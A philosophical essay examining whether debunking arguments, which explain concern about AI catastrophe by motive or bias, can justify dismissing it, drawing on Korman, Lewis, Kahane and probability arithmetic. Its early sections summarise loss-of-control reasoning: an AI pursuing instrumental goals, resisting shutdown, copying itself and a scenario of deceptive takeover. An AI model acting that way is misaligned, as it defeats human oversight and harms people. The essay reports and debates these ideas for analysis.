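# Debunking arguments against concern about AI risk, and what they would need to show

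## What is a debunking argument, and which worry about AI is it aimed at?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of this messaging could be "PR and marketing", with Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both heading for a stock-market listing.

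Hall's remark offers a reason why people at these companies might talk as they do, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because of what causes people to hold it. Remarks like Hall's become debunking arguments when someone draws that conclusion about the belief behind the talk.

Philosophers have aimed debunking arguments at beliefs about morality, religion, mathematics and colour, among other subjects. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same two premises in all of them. The explanatory premise is that the facts about some subject do not explain, in the right way, why people believe what they do about it. The epistemic premise is that beliefs the facts do not explain in this way are defective, usually because they are unjustified. He gives the example of a book about events on a distant planet. A reader who believes the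 book, and then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet, ought to stop believing it. Applied to AI, the argument would be that people expect disaster because of some fear, interest or habit of mind, that the technology's real dangers played no part in producing this expectation, and that it is therefore unjustified.

A first-order argument, by contrast, is about AI itself. Both kinds of argument appear in the open letters that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander exchanged in the autumn of 2026. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3,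 that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just below the human level. This part of the dispute is first-order because it is about machines. But Alexander had also complained that Pinker said, or helped others to say, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, found the accusation puzzling and replied that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. Whether or not the complaint is fair, explaining the fear by maleness is a claim about Alexander and people like him, and it has no bearing on what GPT-9 will be able to do.

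### The worry

AI catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparable, irreversible loss caused by advanced AI. The debate is roughly between the concerned, who think the chance of such a catastrophe is high enough to act on, and the sceptics, who think it is negligible or not worth acting on.

Misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe, for example if somebody used it to design a pathogen. But the more prominent concern in the literature is loss of control, which is what critics have in mind when they talk of projection or a need for apocalypse. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

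The worry starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what we want a machine to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and when his wish was granted he could not eat, because his food turned to gold too. An AI system built to an imperfect specification might likewise pursue a goal other than the one its makers intended.

The next idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation, resources, better cognitive abilities and keeping one's present goals intact. A system whose only goal is to translate a library cannot finish if somebody switches it off halfway, and it would finish sooner with more computers. The same holds for a system whose goal is to cure a disease or win at chess. Because continued operation and resources are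 useful for almost any goal, a good enough planner would tend to go after them, even if it didn't enjoy power or resent people.

The next step in the argument is about capability. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might enter a cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier. If so, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. At some point people would notice that the system was not doing what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down. But a system that needs to keep running and keep its goals has a reason to resist, and one that plans much better than its overseers would probably see their attempts coming.

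Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, recounts *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025. In Pinker's account, a superintelligent system waits until the problem of controlling it appears to have been solved, brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and then exterminates humanity because people have become an impediment. Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which shows that someone can be concerned about the risk and still expect humanity to survive.

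Critics dispute every step. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that the reasoning about useful means would give an AI cause to preserve people, since it would depend on them for energy and chips. Pinker doubts the view of intelligence behind the idea of runaway improvement. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since voiced concern about existential risk, mainly from misuse.

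The worry is also about systems that do not yet exist. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. A critic who only points to the mistakes of current chatbots has therefore said little against the worry.

### Fear, belief, warning and attention

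Even once we know which worry is at issue, a debunker might be trying to explain a feeling of fear, a belief about probability, a public warning, or the attention the subject receives. People often confuse these, and the events of September 2026 help distinguish them.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their builders intend), backed Coxon's post and put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That is a belief about probability, and the blogger Alex Wennerberg was struck by how little fear came with it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that Hubinger reported possible extinction as if it were a "fun little factoid".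 The tone of a post is weak evidence of what its author feels, but an account of why some people dread AI, such as the one Chiang (2017) gives in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* when he connects the fear with capitalism, would not by itself explain a calmly stated estimate. People can also fear something without believing it is likely, as many nervous passengers do when they know their plane is safe.

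The commercial motive Hall suggests could explain when a company's staff speak up and how dramatically, but it leaves open why they hold the view they are publicising. Coxon, by contrast, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* If he is right, the public warnings understate the belief, and a marketing motive would explain much less. But he is a party to the dispute, and outsiders can't check private conversations. Neither his denial nor Hall's suspicion shows what Hubinger's 10 per cent is based on.

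Explaining why people warn about AI matters to those who have only the warning to go on. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what others report by attributing biases to them. If the warnings from Anthropic's researchers turn out to be advertising, someone who worries only because those researchers do, and who has never examined the reasoning about instrumental convergence, loses much more of their reason to worry than someone who has worked through that reasoning.

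The remaining case is the attention that AI risk receives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* asks why Coxon's posts made such an impact when their claims were old. Bostrom had published a book on the subject in 2014, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. The article's answers include growing unease about the pace of AI, an industry that has set the terms of debate, and a tradition of stories about murderous artificial beings that goes back to *Frankenstein*. These are plausible explanations of the headlines, but unease in 2026 cannot explain what Bostrom thought in 2014. The old stories might, but that is a separate claim and would need its own evidence. The article disagrees with people concerned about AI risk over "the framing", not the probabilities.

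The four can cause one another. Fear may raise someone's estimate of the risk, and heavy coverage may persuade more people. So a debunker can start from the fear or the coverage and argue that it led to the belief, but also has to show that it did. That link may hold for a newspaper reader but not for Hubinger.

### Undercutting and rebutting

Suppose that a debunker does reach the belief, and the explanation is correct. What follows about AI?

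A defeater is something that cancels or reduces the justification for a belief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief, while a rebutting defeater gives reason to think the belief is false. When the reader of Korman's book discovers that it is fiction, the discovery is an undercutting defeater. The book no longer supports any view about the planet, though the planet may still be just as the book describes. If a telescope showed bare rock where the book had cities, that would be a rebutting defeater.

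Debunking arguments undercut the grounds for a belief. Korman says they cannot on their own show that the belief is inaccurate, since the believer may have been right by luck. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2 per cent, moves to 6 after reading Hubinger's post, and then learns that the post was a marketing exercise with no sincere judgement behind it. She should go back to about 2. She has no new reason to go to zero, because her original estimate didn't depend on the post.

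This limits what sceptics can achieve by debunking. Showing that concerned people have no good grounds for their estimate doesn't show that the risk is negligible, which is a much stronger claim about AI and needs first-order support. Debunking can still help a sceptic who already has such support. Korman notes that it can remove the motivation people had for resisting an independent argument. A sceptic with a strong case that AI will stay controllable might use debunking to explain why so many clever people remain unmoved by it.

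### Objections that are not debunking

Much criticism of people who worry about AI risk does not depend on where their belief came from. Swoboda and colleagues take three arguments popular in the press, restate them as premises and conclusions, and find none strong enough to justify setting the risk aside.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) gives a recent version. This claim is about the effects of the discussion, so it could be true even if the danger were real. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes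 while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They allow that there may be some trade-offs. However, their evidence mostly stops in 2024, so it doesn't show what the much more prominent debate of September 2026 displaced.

People who make the Distraction Argument often add a debunking claim. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, has described the talk of existential threat as a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Calling the talk a tactic is a claim about motives as well as effects, since it implies that people produce the talk in order to divert attention. The claim about motives is the debunking part because it offers an explanation of why people give the warning.

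According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten our existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor foresight, so we should work on those failings and can give little attention to scenarios of AI takeover. The argument combines a first-order claim about what would cause a catastrophe with a claim about priorities. Swoboda and colleagues object that the causal claim is either doubtful or empty. It is doubtful because researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. If a defender counts this as frailty too, then every technological harm counts as frailty and the claim gives no guidance. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying those same takeover scenarios.

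The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that humanity would pass several points at which it could stop a dangerous AI, from deciding whether to build it to deciding whether to switch it off. Pinker's short version, about a hypothetical doomsday computer, is "don't build one." The argument is a first-order prediction about what people will be able to do. People concerned about AI risk accept part of it, since a campaign to pause AI development presupposes that pausing is possible, and Coxon called himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination". Swoboda and colleagues think the early checkpoints depend on people recognising a dangerous system in time and agreeing not to build it, and they note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. They doubt the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence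 could copy itself, hack its way to what it needed and prepare for a shutdown.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute. A reader who rejected its conclusion about checkpoints for that reason would be making a debunking argument. A first-order objection would be that the paper dismisses the later checkpoints by assuming that a superintelligence would have nearly unlimited skill at hacking, planning and persuasion, when much of what the sceptics dispute is whether any machine will have such skill.

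## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

A reader who rejected that conclusion because of Uuk's employer would be committing what many logic textbooks call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. But facts about a belief's origin are sometimes relevant, which is why we ask how a witness knows what she claims to know. So we can't dismiss debunking arguments about AI risk without looking at particular cases.

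### The genetic fallacy

The idea is about a hundred years old. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler, reviewing Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy*, accused Durant of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant putting psychology in the place of logic. The philosopher Maarten Boudry credits the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 textbook on logic and scientific method. According to Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the term originally applied only to confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how scientists arrived at it. Writers have since extended it to beliefs of every kind, and textbooks disagree about its limits. Some count only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, while others also count attempts to support one, such as accepting a view because it came from someone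 brave.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied much of the reasoning behind the genetic fallacy in 1938. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) explains that he separated the context of discovery, which is the thinking that leads someone to an idea, from the context of justification, which is the case that can be made for it. Psychologists and historians study the first, while the second is a matter of logic and evidence. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who was working on the structure of benzene and thought of a ring after he sat tired in front of a fire and hallucinated snakes forming a circle. He then did experiments, which a chemist would be ignoring if they rejected the ring because the idea came from a hallucination.

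Klement gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. We can't infer from this that her position is wrong. If she had taken it even though it cost her campaign funds, we might admire her courage, but we still couldn't infer that she was right. Likewise, neither Anthropic's coming stock-market listing nor Coxon's resignation settles whether the warnings are true.

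Boudry discusses people who object to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them. He replies that we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, and would have discovered this even if the Nazi party had never existed. The origin of the bans doesn't matter because that evidence is so strong. Nobody has evidence this strong that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, so we can't dismiss the origins of people's beliefs about it as quickly.

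### Bulverism

In *The Future of an Illusion*, Freud argued that people believe good is rewarded and evil punished after death because they need to make their helplessness bearable. According to Ward's summary, he concluded that nobody is justified in holding this belief. This is a debunking argument in the sense used here, since its conclusion is about justification. In *Bulverism* (1944), the writer C. S. Lewis attacked a cruder habit that he thought Freud's and Marx's followers had spread.

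Lewis writes that when something seemed obviously true to a hundred people, others used to suppose that it probably was true. Now, he says, a Freudian will claim that the hundred all admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother-complex, and a Marxist will claim that they all value freedom because they belong to a class that profits from it. On this view, their thoughts are "tainted at the source".

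Lewis asks anyone who talks like this whether all thoughts are tainted or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue as well. If the taint doesn't make thoughts untrue, it is no objection to what the hundred people believe. The only workable answer is that some thoughts are tainted and others aren't, and then the critic needs a way to tell which. Lewis doesn't think it will help to check whether someone wants a belief to be true, because some of the things he would like to believe must in fact be true.

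Suppose, he says, that he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank, but somebody suspects wishful thinking. The only way to find out is to check the figures. His psychology becomes relevant only if the critic finds a mistake, and then it may help to explain why he made it.

Bulverism is Lewis's name for assuming, without checking, that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The remark about maleness that Alexander complained of has the same form.

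Lewis also points out that either side can make this kind of argument. An atheist can say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. A Christian can reply that modern people have every reason to hope that the morality they are rejecting isn't backed by eternal penalties. In the argument about AI, a sceptic can say that safety researchers predict catastrophe because it makes their work seem momentous. A safety researcher can reply that sceptics dismiss the danger because they want to go on building AI, or investing in it, with a clear conscience. Even if both explanations are correct, we still don't know whether a capable system with a badly specified goal would resist being switched off. Lewis observes that the bad motives on both sides would remain however the question about Christianity came out. Finding a motive that would be there whether or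 not a claim is true therefore gives us no evidence about the claim.

All this seems right as a rule of argument for people who can check the sum. But Lewis also says that you can never reach a conclusion about his balance by examining his state of mind, and that is true only if you can see the accounts. If they are locked in a safe and you have only his word for the balance, you should trust his total less when you learn that he was drunk when he added up the figures, or that he is trying to borrow money from you. Most people are in roughly this position with AI catastrophe. They can read the arguments, but they can't easily judge how far current systems are from dangerous ones, so they rely on people who seem to know.

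Lewis doesn't entirely reject the principle behind debunking, either. Later in the essay he distinguishes causes from reasons and says that a belief is worthless if causes alone can account for it. (He needs this claim for an argument that human reason cannot be a product of nature.) He objects that Bulverists assume, without showing it, that their opponents have causes while they themselves have reasons. By Lewis's own standard, someone who really showed that a belief had no reasons behind it would have shown something important.

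### When origins matter

Learning where a belief came from can remove your reason for holding it without showing that it is false. Suppose you glance at a clock, see that it reads ten past three, and then learn that it stopped last week. It may be ten past three, but the clock no longer gives you any reason to think so. Similarly, if a witness describes a robbery in detail and you discover that she was in another city that day, her account may still be true, but her testimony gives you no reason to believe it.

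*The Epistemology of Genealogies* (McBrayer, 2018) quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, one pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he won. You find out that somebody once slipped you the first pill. Your belief is true, but you should stop relying on it until you have looked the battle up, because you would have been just as confident that Napoleon won if somebody had given you the other pill.

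McBrayer gives the example of a car whose fuel gauge reads "full". If a friend tests the gauge and finds it accurate, you have more reason to think the tank is full. If he finds that the wire between the tank and the gauge is cut, you should withhold judgement, because the needle no longer responds to the fuel level. If he finds that the factory installed the float backwards, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, you have reason to think the tank is empty. Facts about the origin of a belief can therefore support it, undercut it or rebut it. McBrayer concludes that there is no such thing as the genetic fallacy, although he agrees that origins are sometimes irrelevant.

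They are irrelevant, he thinks, when the cause of a belief is not the evidence for it and has no connection with the truth. "Why do you believe that?" can ask for a cause or a reason. With the fuel gauge, both have the same answer, because the reading caused the belief and is also the evidence for it. Kekulé's vision caused his belief, but his experiments are the evidence, so discrediting the vision does not weaken his support. Someone who first became frightened of AI while watching *The Terminator*, but now relies on the argument about instrumental convergence, is in the same position. A critic who brings up the film explains how the worry began but does not address that argument.

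A debunker has to find out what the belief is based on now and show that its cause is off-track, meaning that the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. Such causes are central to Guy Kahane's schema for debunking arguments.

Elliott Sober, in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, shows why this independence matters. He imagines deciding how many people are in his classroom by drawing a slip of paper from an urn of a hundred slips, each with a different number. He draws 78 and announces that exactly 78 people are present. His colleague Rebos counts her class carefully and arrives at 104. We can reasonably conclude that he is probably wrong and she is probably right, because the number of people in the room influenced her belief but not his. Sober thinks the textbooks are correct if they mean that we cannot deduce whether a belief is true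 from its origin, but wrong if they mean that an origin never gives us any evidence.

Klement's claim that an unreliable origin doesn't make a belief likely to be false is consistent with Sober's example, though the two seem at first to conflict. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so learning that someone consulted one is no evidence against the answer. A random source leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, whether it was high or low. The chance that exactly 78 people were present was already small before Sober put his hand in the urn, because so many other numbers were possible, and drawing the slip didn't change it. The eight-ball likewise doesn't change the probability of an answer that was as likely as not to begin with.

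Sober applies the test to people who argue that no ethical statement is true because evolution and upbringing explain our ethical beliefs. They would have to describe the processes that produce the beliefs and the facts that would make the beliefs true, then show that the two are independent. Naming "evolution" and "socialisation" does very little of this. Sober notes that upbringing also explains most people's mathematical beliefs, and nobody concludes that mathematics is false. The same objection applies to someone who points out that many people concerned about AI risk picked up their worry from friends or internet forums, since people learn true things that way too. Whether this origin is off-track depends on how the people they learned it from came to believe it.

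Klement also describes a case where a debunking explanation is a good reply. People sometimes argue from the existence of a belief to its truth. For example, they say that nearly everyone believes in physical objects, and that the best explanation is that physical objects exist and cause the belief. We can argue in the same way that many of the people who know most about AI are worried about it, and that the best explanation is that they have noticed a real danger. This argument depends on a claim about why these people are worried, so a critic can refute it by giving a better explanation of their worry.

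Such arguments are fragile because new facts can change which explanation is best. In Klement's example, we expect a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store to buy something, until we notice that he is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. A motive to exaggerate might also change which explanation is best, if it is strong enough and we have good evidence of it.

This also affects people who have examined the arguments for themselves, though less than people who rely on testimony. A mathematician who has just finished a long and surprising proof may trust it because she rarely makes mistakes. If she then recalls that she finished it under great stress and pressure to publish, she has less reason to trust it and ought to check it again, even though the proof itself hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe convincing, and then learns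 that he badly wanted to be convinced, has a reason to recheck the steps but not yet a reason to think that any particular step fails.

### The arithmetic of debunking

Probability lets us say how far a successful debunking should move someone. What we need is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. To apply it, we turn the starting probability, or prior, into odds and multiply:

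odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman gives AI catastrophe a prior probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. (All the figures here are invented to show the method and are not estimates of the actual risk.) She then learns that many informed people are concerned. She thinks there was a 60 per cent chance of finding this much concern if the danger is real and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent.

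Now suppose a debunker persuades her that informed people are so fond of apocalyptic stories that the chance of finding this much concern was 60 per cent even without any danger. The ratio is now 60 divided by 60, or 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing. She returns to 10 per cent, not to zero, because her prior never depended on the testimony. If the debunker only persuades her to raise the chance of concern without danger from 20 to 40 per cent, the ratio is 1.5 and she ends up at about 14 per cent.

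Suppose she also knows of an argument about AI itself with a likelihood ratio of 4. On its own, it would raise her probability from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. If it is independent of the testimony, she can multiply its ratio by the testimony's ratio of 3, which gives 12 and a probability of about 57 per cent.

| What she takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of catastrophe |
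|---|---|---|---|
| Her prior only | none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Informed people's concern | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The same concern, fully debunked | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The independent argument alone | 4 | 4 to 9 | about 31% |
| The argument and the concern | 12 | 12 to 9 | about 57% |
| Concern that is likelier without danger | 1/3 | 1 to 27 | about 4% |

So completely debunking the testimony takes someone who has both kinds of evidence from about 57 per cent to about 31 per cent. That is a large drop, but it still leaves her well above where she started.

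However, 57 per cent may be too high, since many of the informed people may be concerned because of that same argument. If so, she would be counting it twice, once when she assesses it and again when she defers to people it convinced. She should then give their testimony a ratio much nearer to 1, and her probability should have been closer to 31 per cent from the start, even if nobody had debunked anything.

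To push her below 10 per cent, a critic needs a likelihood ratio of less than 1, which means showing that informed people would be more likely to voice concern if there were no danger than if there were. With a ratio of one third, her odds fall to 1 to 27 and her probability to about 4 per cent. The fuel gauge with the reversed float is a source of this kind. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, says that we can show a belief is likely to be false if its origin is of a kind that we know typically distorts, such as being dead drunk. A man's loud insistence that he is fit to drive may well be evidence that he isn't. But Klement thinks such cases are rare, and it is hard to construct a convincing one for AI. A critic might suggest that a company with a truly deadly product would keep quiet about it, so that loud warnings are a sign of safety. That is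 possible, but the critic would need evidence that companies behave this way, and the argument would not cover people who don't work for an AI company.

A ratio under 1 is also a stronger requirement than it may appear, because a source can be wrong most of the time and still raise the probability of what it reports. Klement calls a process "anti-reliable" if it produces many more false beliefs than true ones, and someone might say that warnings of doom fit that description, since most have turned out to be wrong. Suppose, though, that ten of a thousand new technologies are catastrophically dangerous. People raise the alarm about nine of those ten and about 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Of the 108 alarms, 99 are false, but a technology that sets off an alarm has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 per cent for a technology picked at random. A long record of false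 alarms can therefore justify thinking that the latest one is probably false, but not treating it as evidence of safety.

None of this determines the prior, and much of the disagreement about AI is probably about the prior. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent and accepts the ratio of 3 reaches only 0.3 per cent, so debunking the testimony makes almost no difference to him. A critic might instead try to debunk the woman's prior by arguing that she took her 10 per cent from science fiction. If that were true, she should stop relying on the figure, but she would then need another one, and she would have to make claims about machines to defend it.

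### Many experts, one bias

So far the concern of informed people has counted as a single piece of evidence. If each expert's concern instead counted separately, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and each expert judged independently of the rest, two experts would take the woman from 10 per cent to 50, three would take her to 75, and ten would take her above 99.9.

That calculation is reliable only if the opinions are independent. Ten thermometers are better than one because their errors tend to cancel out, but if they all came from a batch that reads five degrees too high, they will agree and still be wrong. Similarly, if the Freudian is right that the same complex produced the opinions of all hundred of Lewis's admirers of Elizabeth I, the other ninety-nine opinions add no evidence to the first.

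A shared bias matters even if we aren't sure it exists. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that ten experts share some bias that would have made all of them concerned even if AI were harmless. Then the probability that they all voice concern if AI is harmless is at least 10 per cent. The probability that they all voice concern if AI is dangerous is at most 100 per cent. So the likelihood ratio for their agreement is at most 10, and it would still be at most 10 if there were a thousand of them. With a prior of 10 per cent, the woman can't go above about 53 per cent based on their agreement alone. If the chance of a shared bias were 50 per cent, the ratio would be at most 2, and she couldn't go above about 18 per cent.

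Members of a group may share a bias because they learned the subject from the same few teachers or work for companies with the same interests. Self-selection can have the same effect. If mainly worried people choose careers in AI safety, a survey of AI safety researchers will find a lot of worry whether or not it is justified. Even unbiased experts can depend on one another, if they have all accepted the same argument. Their agreement then adds little evidence beyond the argument itself, except to the extent that they separately checked it for mistakes.

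So agreement between people with different backgrounds and interests should count for more. Hubinger and Coxon both worked at Anthropic, so a single explanation might account for both of their warnings. Hinton gave his after leaving Google, and Anthropic's plans for a listing can't explain it. All three warnings may still share a cause, such as a professional culture that prizes intelligence and so expects a great deal from it. But the debunker then has to argue for this broader cause and show that it would have produced the worry even if there were no danger. The same ceiling applies to sceptics who agree with one another.

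## What must a debunking argument show to be sound?

A debunker who blames the worry about AI on a professional culture, or on anything else, has to get from "this is why they think so" to "they aren't justified in thinking so". Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the argument that makes this step. Its two premises are close to the ones Korman finds in all debunking arguments:

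- Causal premise: X explains why a person believes something.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.

It follows that the person's belief is unjustified. Kahane's main subject is evolution and morality, but he means the schema to apply to beliefs of any kind.

### Kahane's two premises

Kahane's first example is a medical hypothesis that Karl Marx had hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing, and that his views on alienation came from it. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject those views because of the diagnosis alone. Marx gave reasons for them, and a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons.

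A belief formed by flipping a coin, like the one Sober draws from his urn, doesn't depend on the facts. Few people form opinions this way, but self-interest, vanity and pessimism can have a similar effect. Kahane imagines a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Her belief that he behaved well doesn't depend on how he behaved, and once she realises this she has an undercutting defeater. On some theories of justification she was entitled to the belief until then, but Kahane says she isn't entitled to it afterwards on any plausible theory.

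The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this casts no doubt on relativity. His modest musical talent helped lead him to physics, where he came to believe in relativity because of the evidence. According to Kahane, a debunking argument works only if the off-track cause explains the belief in a way that rules out a role for anything that tracks the truth.

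Marx's disease would not undermine his belief if it only drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. It also would not do so if the disease produced the belief, but the belief led him to look for reasons and he found good ones that sustained it from then on. Kahane calls this second case post hoc justification. In post hoc rationalisation, the off-track influence also shapes the reasons, so they are not an independent check on the belief.

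### Why a loose standard debunks everything

Showing that something irrelevant had a large influence on a belief is not enough to satisfy the causal premise, because that is true of most of what anybody believes.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) shows how widely an argument about influence can apply. Street lists judgements that people in many times and cultures accept, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. She then considers creatures with opposite judgements, who would see danger to their own lives as a reason for doing something, or kinship as a reason for harming someone. Such creatures would have left few descendants. She concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, alongside culture, history and rational reflection.

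Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Realists can say that natural selection had no relation to these truths, but then most of our value judgements are probably mistaken. Or they can say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, which Street rejects on scientific grounds. She keeps the values and gives up realism. Kahane contrasts her with Richard Joyce, who thinks that moral claims purport to describe facts independent of our attitudes. Joyce concludes from a similar argument that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs, though we might keep them as useful fictions.

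Kahane uses these arguments against philosophers who want to discredit only some moral beliefs. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution to discredit the intuition that it is wrong to push one person onto a trolley's track to save five, and they expect to do so without discrediting utilitarianism. But evolution also explains why people think that pain is bad, and utilitarianism depends on that belief. So if evolutionary explanations discredit the trolley intuition, they threaten utilitarianism too.

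The same problem could arise for someone who argues that people fear AI because evolution made them wary of powerful strangers. Evolution presumably also made people wary of cliffs, and they are right to be. Kahane assumes that evolution gave us senses that reliably track facts about our surroundings. An evolutionary origin is therefore not enough to make a belief about danger off-track, and the debunker has to explain why the fear of AI in particular fails to track real danger.

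Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a more everyday version of the problem. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. (Analytic truths, such as "bachelors are unmarried", are supposed to be true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

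White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that explaining a belief is often a way of defending it. White believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, and that memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for holding it. According to Vavova, White thinks that any force Cohen's discovery has comes from disagreement. Intelligent people at Harvard looked at the same arguments and rejected the distinction, which would give Cohen a reason for doubt even if he knew nothing about what had influenced him.

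White is also suspicious of a principle that seems to lie behind such worries, which is that we need a reason independent of our own reasoning to think that our reasoning has reached the truth. Nobody can meet that requirement for everything at once. If you had to show that you weren't a brain in a vat without relying on anything that a brain in a vat might also believe, you could never start. White concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to endorse our reasoning without an independent reason.

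Vavova agrees that the principle leads to general scepticism, but she thinks a weaker one can separate harmful influences from harmless ones. She illustrates it with an imaginary experiment. Researchers show you a short video and then some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data overwhelming and buy your grandmother a dog. The researchers then write to say that half of the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way. All the primed participants ended up with the belief that the cues promoted. The researchers can't tell you which half you were in.

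You can't reply that the data really are overwhelming and so you must have been lucky, because that relies on the judgement the letter has just called into question. The experimenter is in a better position. Somebody may once have primed her too, but she has no evidence of it, whereas you have learned that there was a 50 per cent chance that you were primed.

Vavova's principle is that you should revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A stricter principle, which White is suspicious of, would require you to revise whenever you lack an independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. The two principles differ for someone whose every other belief rests on the disputed one. When she sets that belief aside, she has no independent reason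 either way, so Vavova's principle lets her keep her confidence while the stricter one requires her to revise it.

Vavova doesn't accept that the worry is only about disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to distrust their beliefs.

On her view, Cohen probably did have to revise his belief. He thought that Harvard would have trained him just as well, and if there is a fact about the distinction, then the students of one school were wrong. But she also imagines a case in which W. V. Quine, at Harvard, was very charismatic and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was very dull. Harvard students would then have been more likely to be swayed by their teacher's charisma, and Cohen could have worried less about his own view.

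I think debunkers should have to give evidence that a motive such as vanity or fear actually produced the belief. Most casual debunking fails to do this. A person could always believe something for such a motive, and pointing that out gives no evidence that they do.

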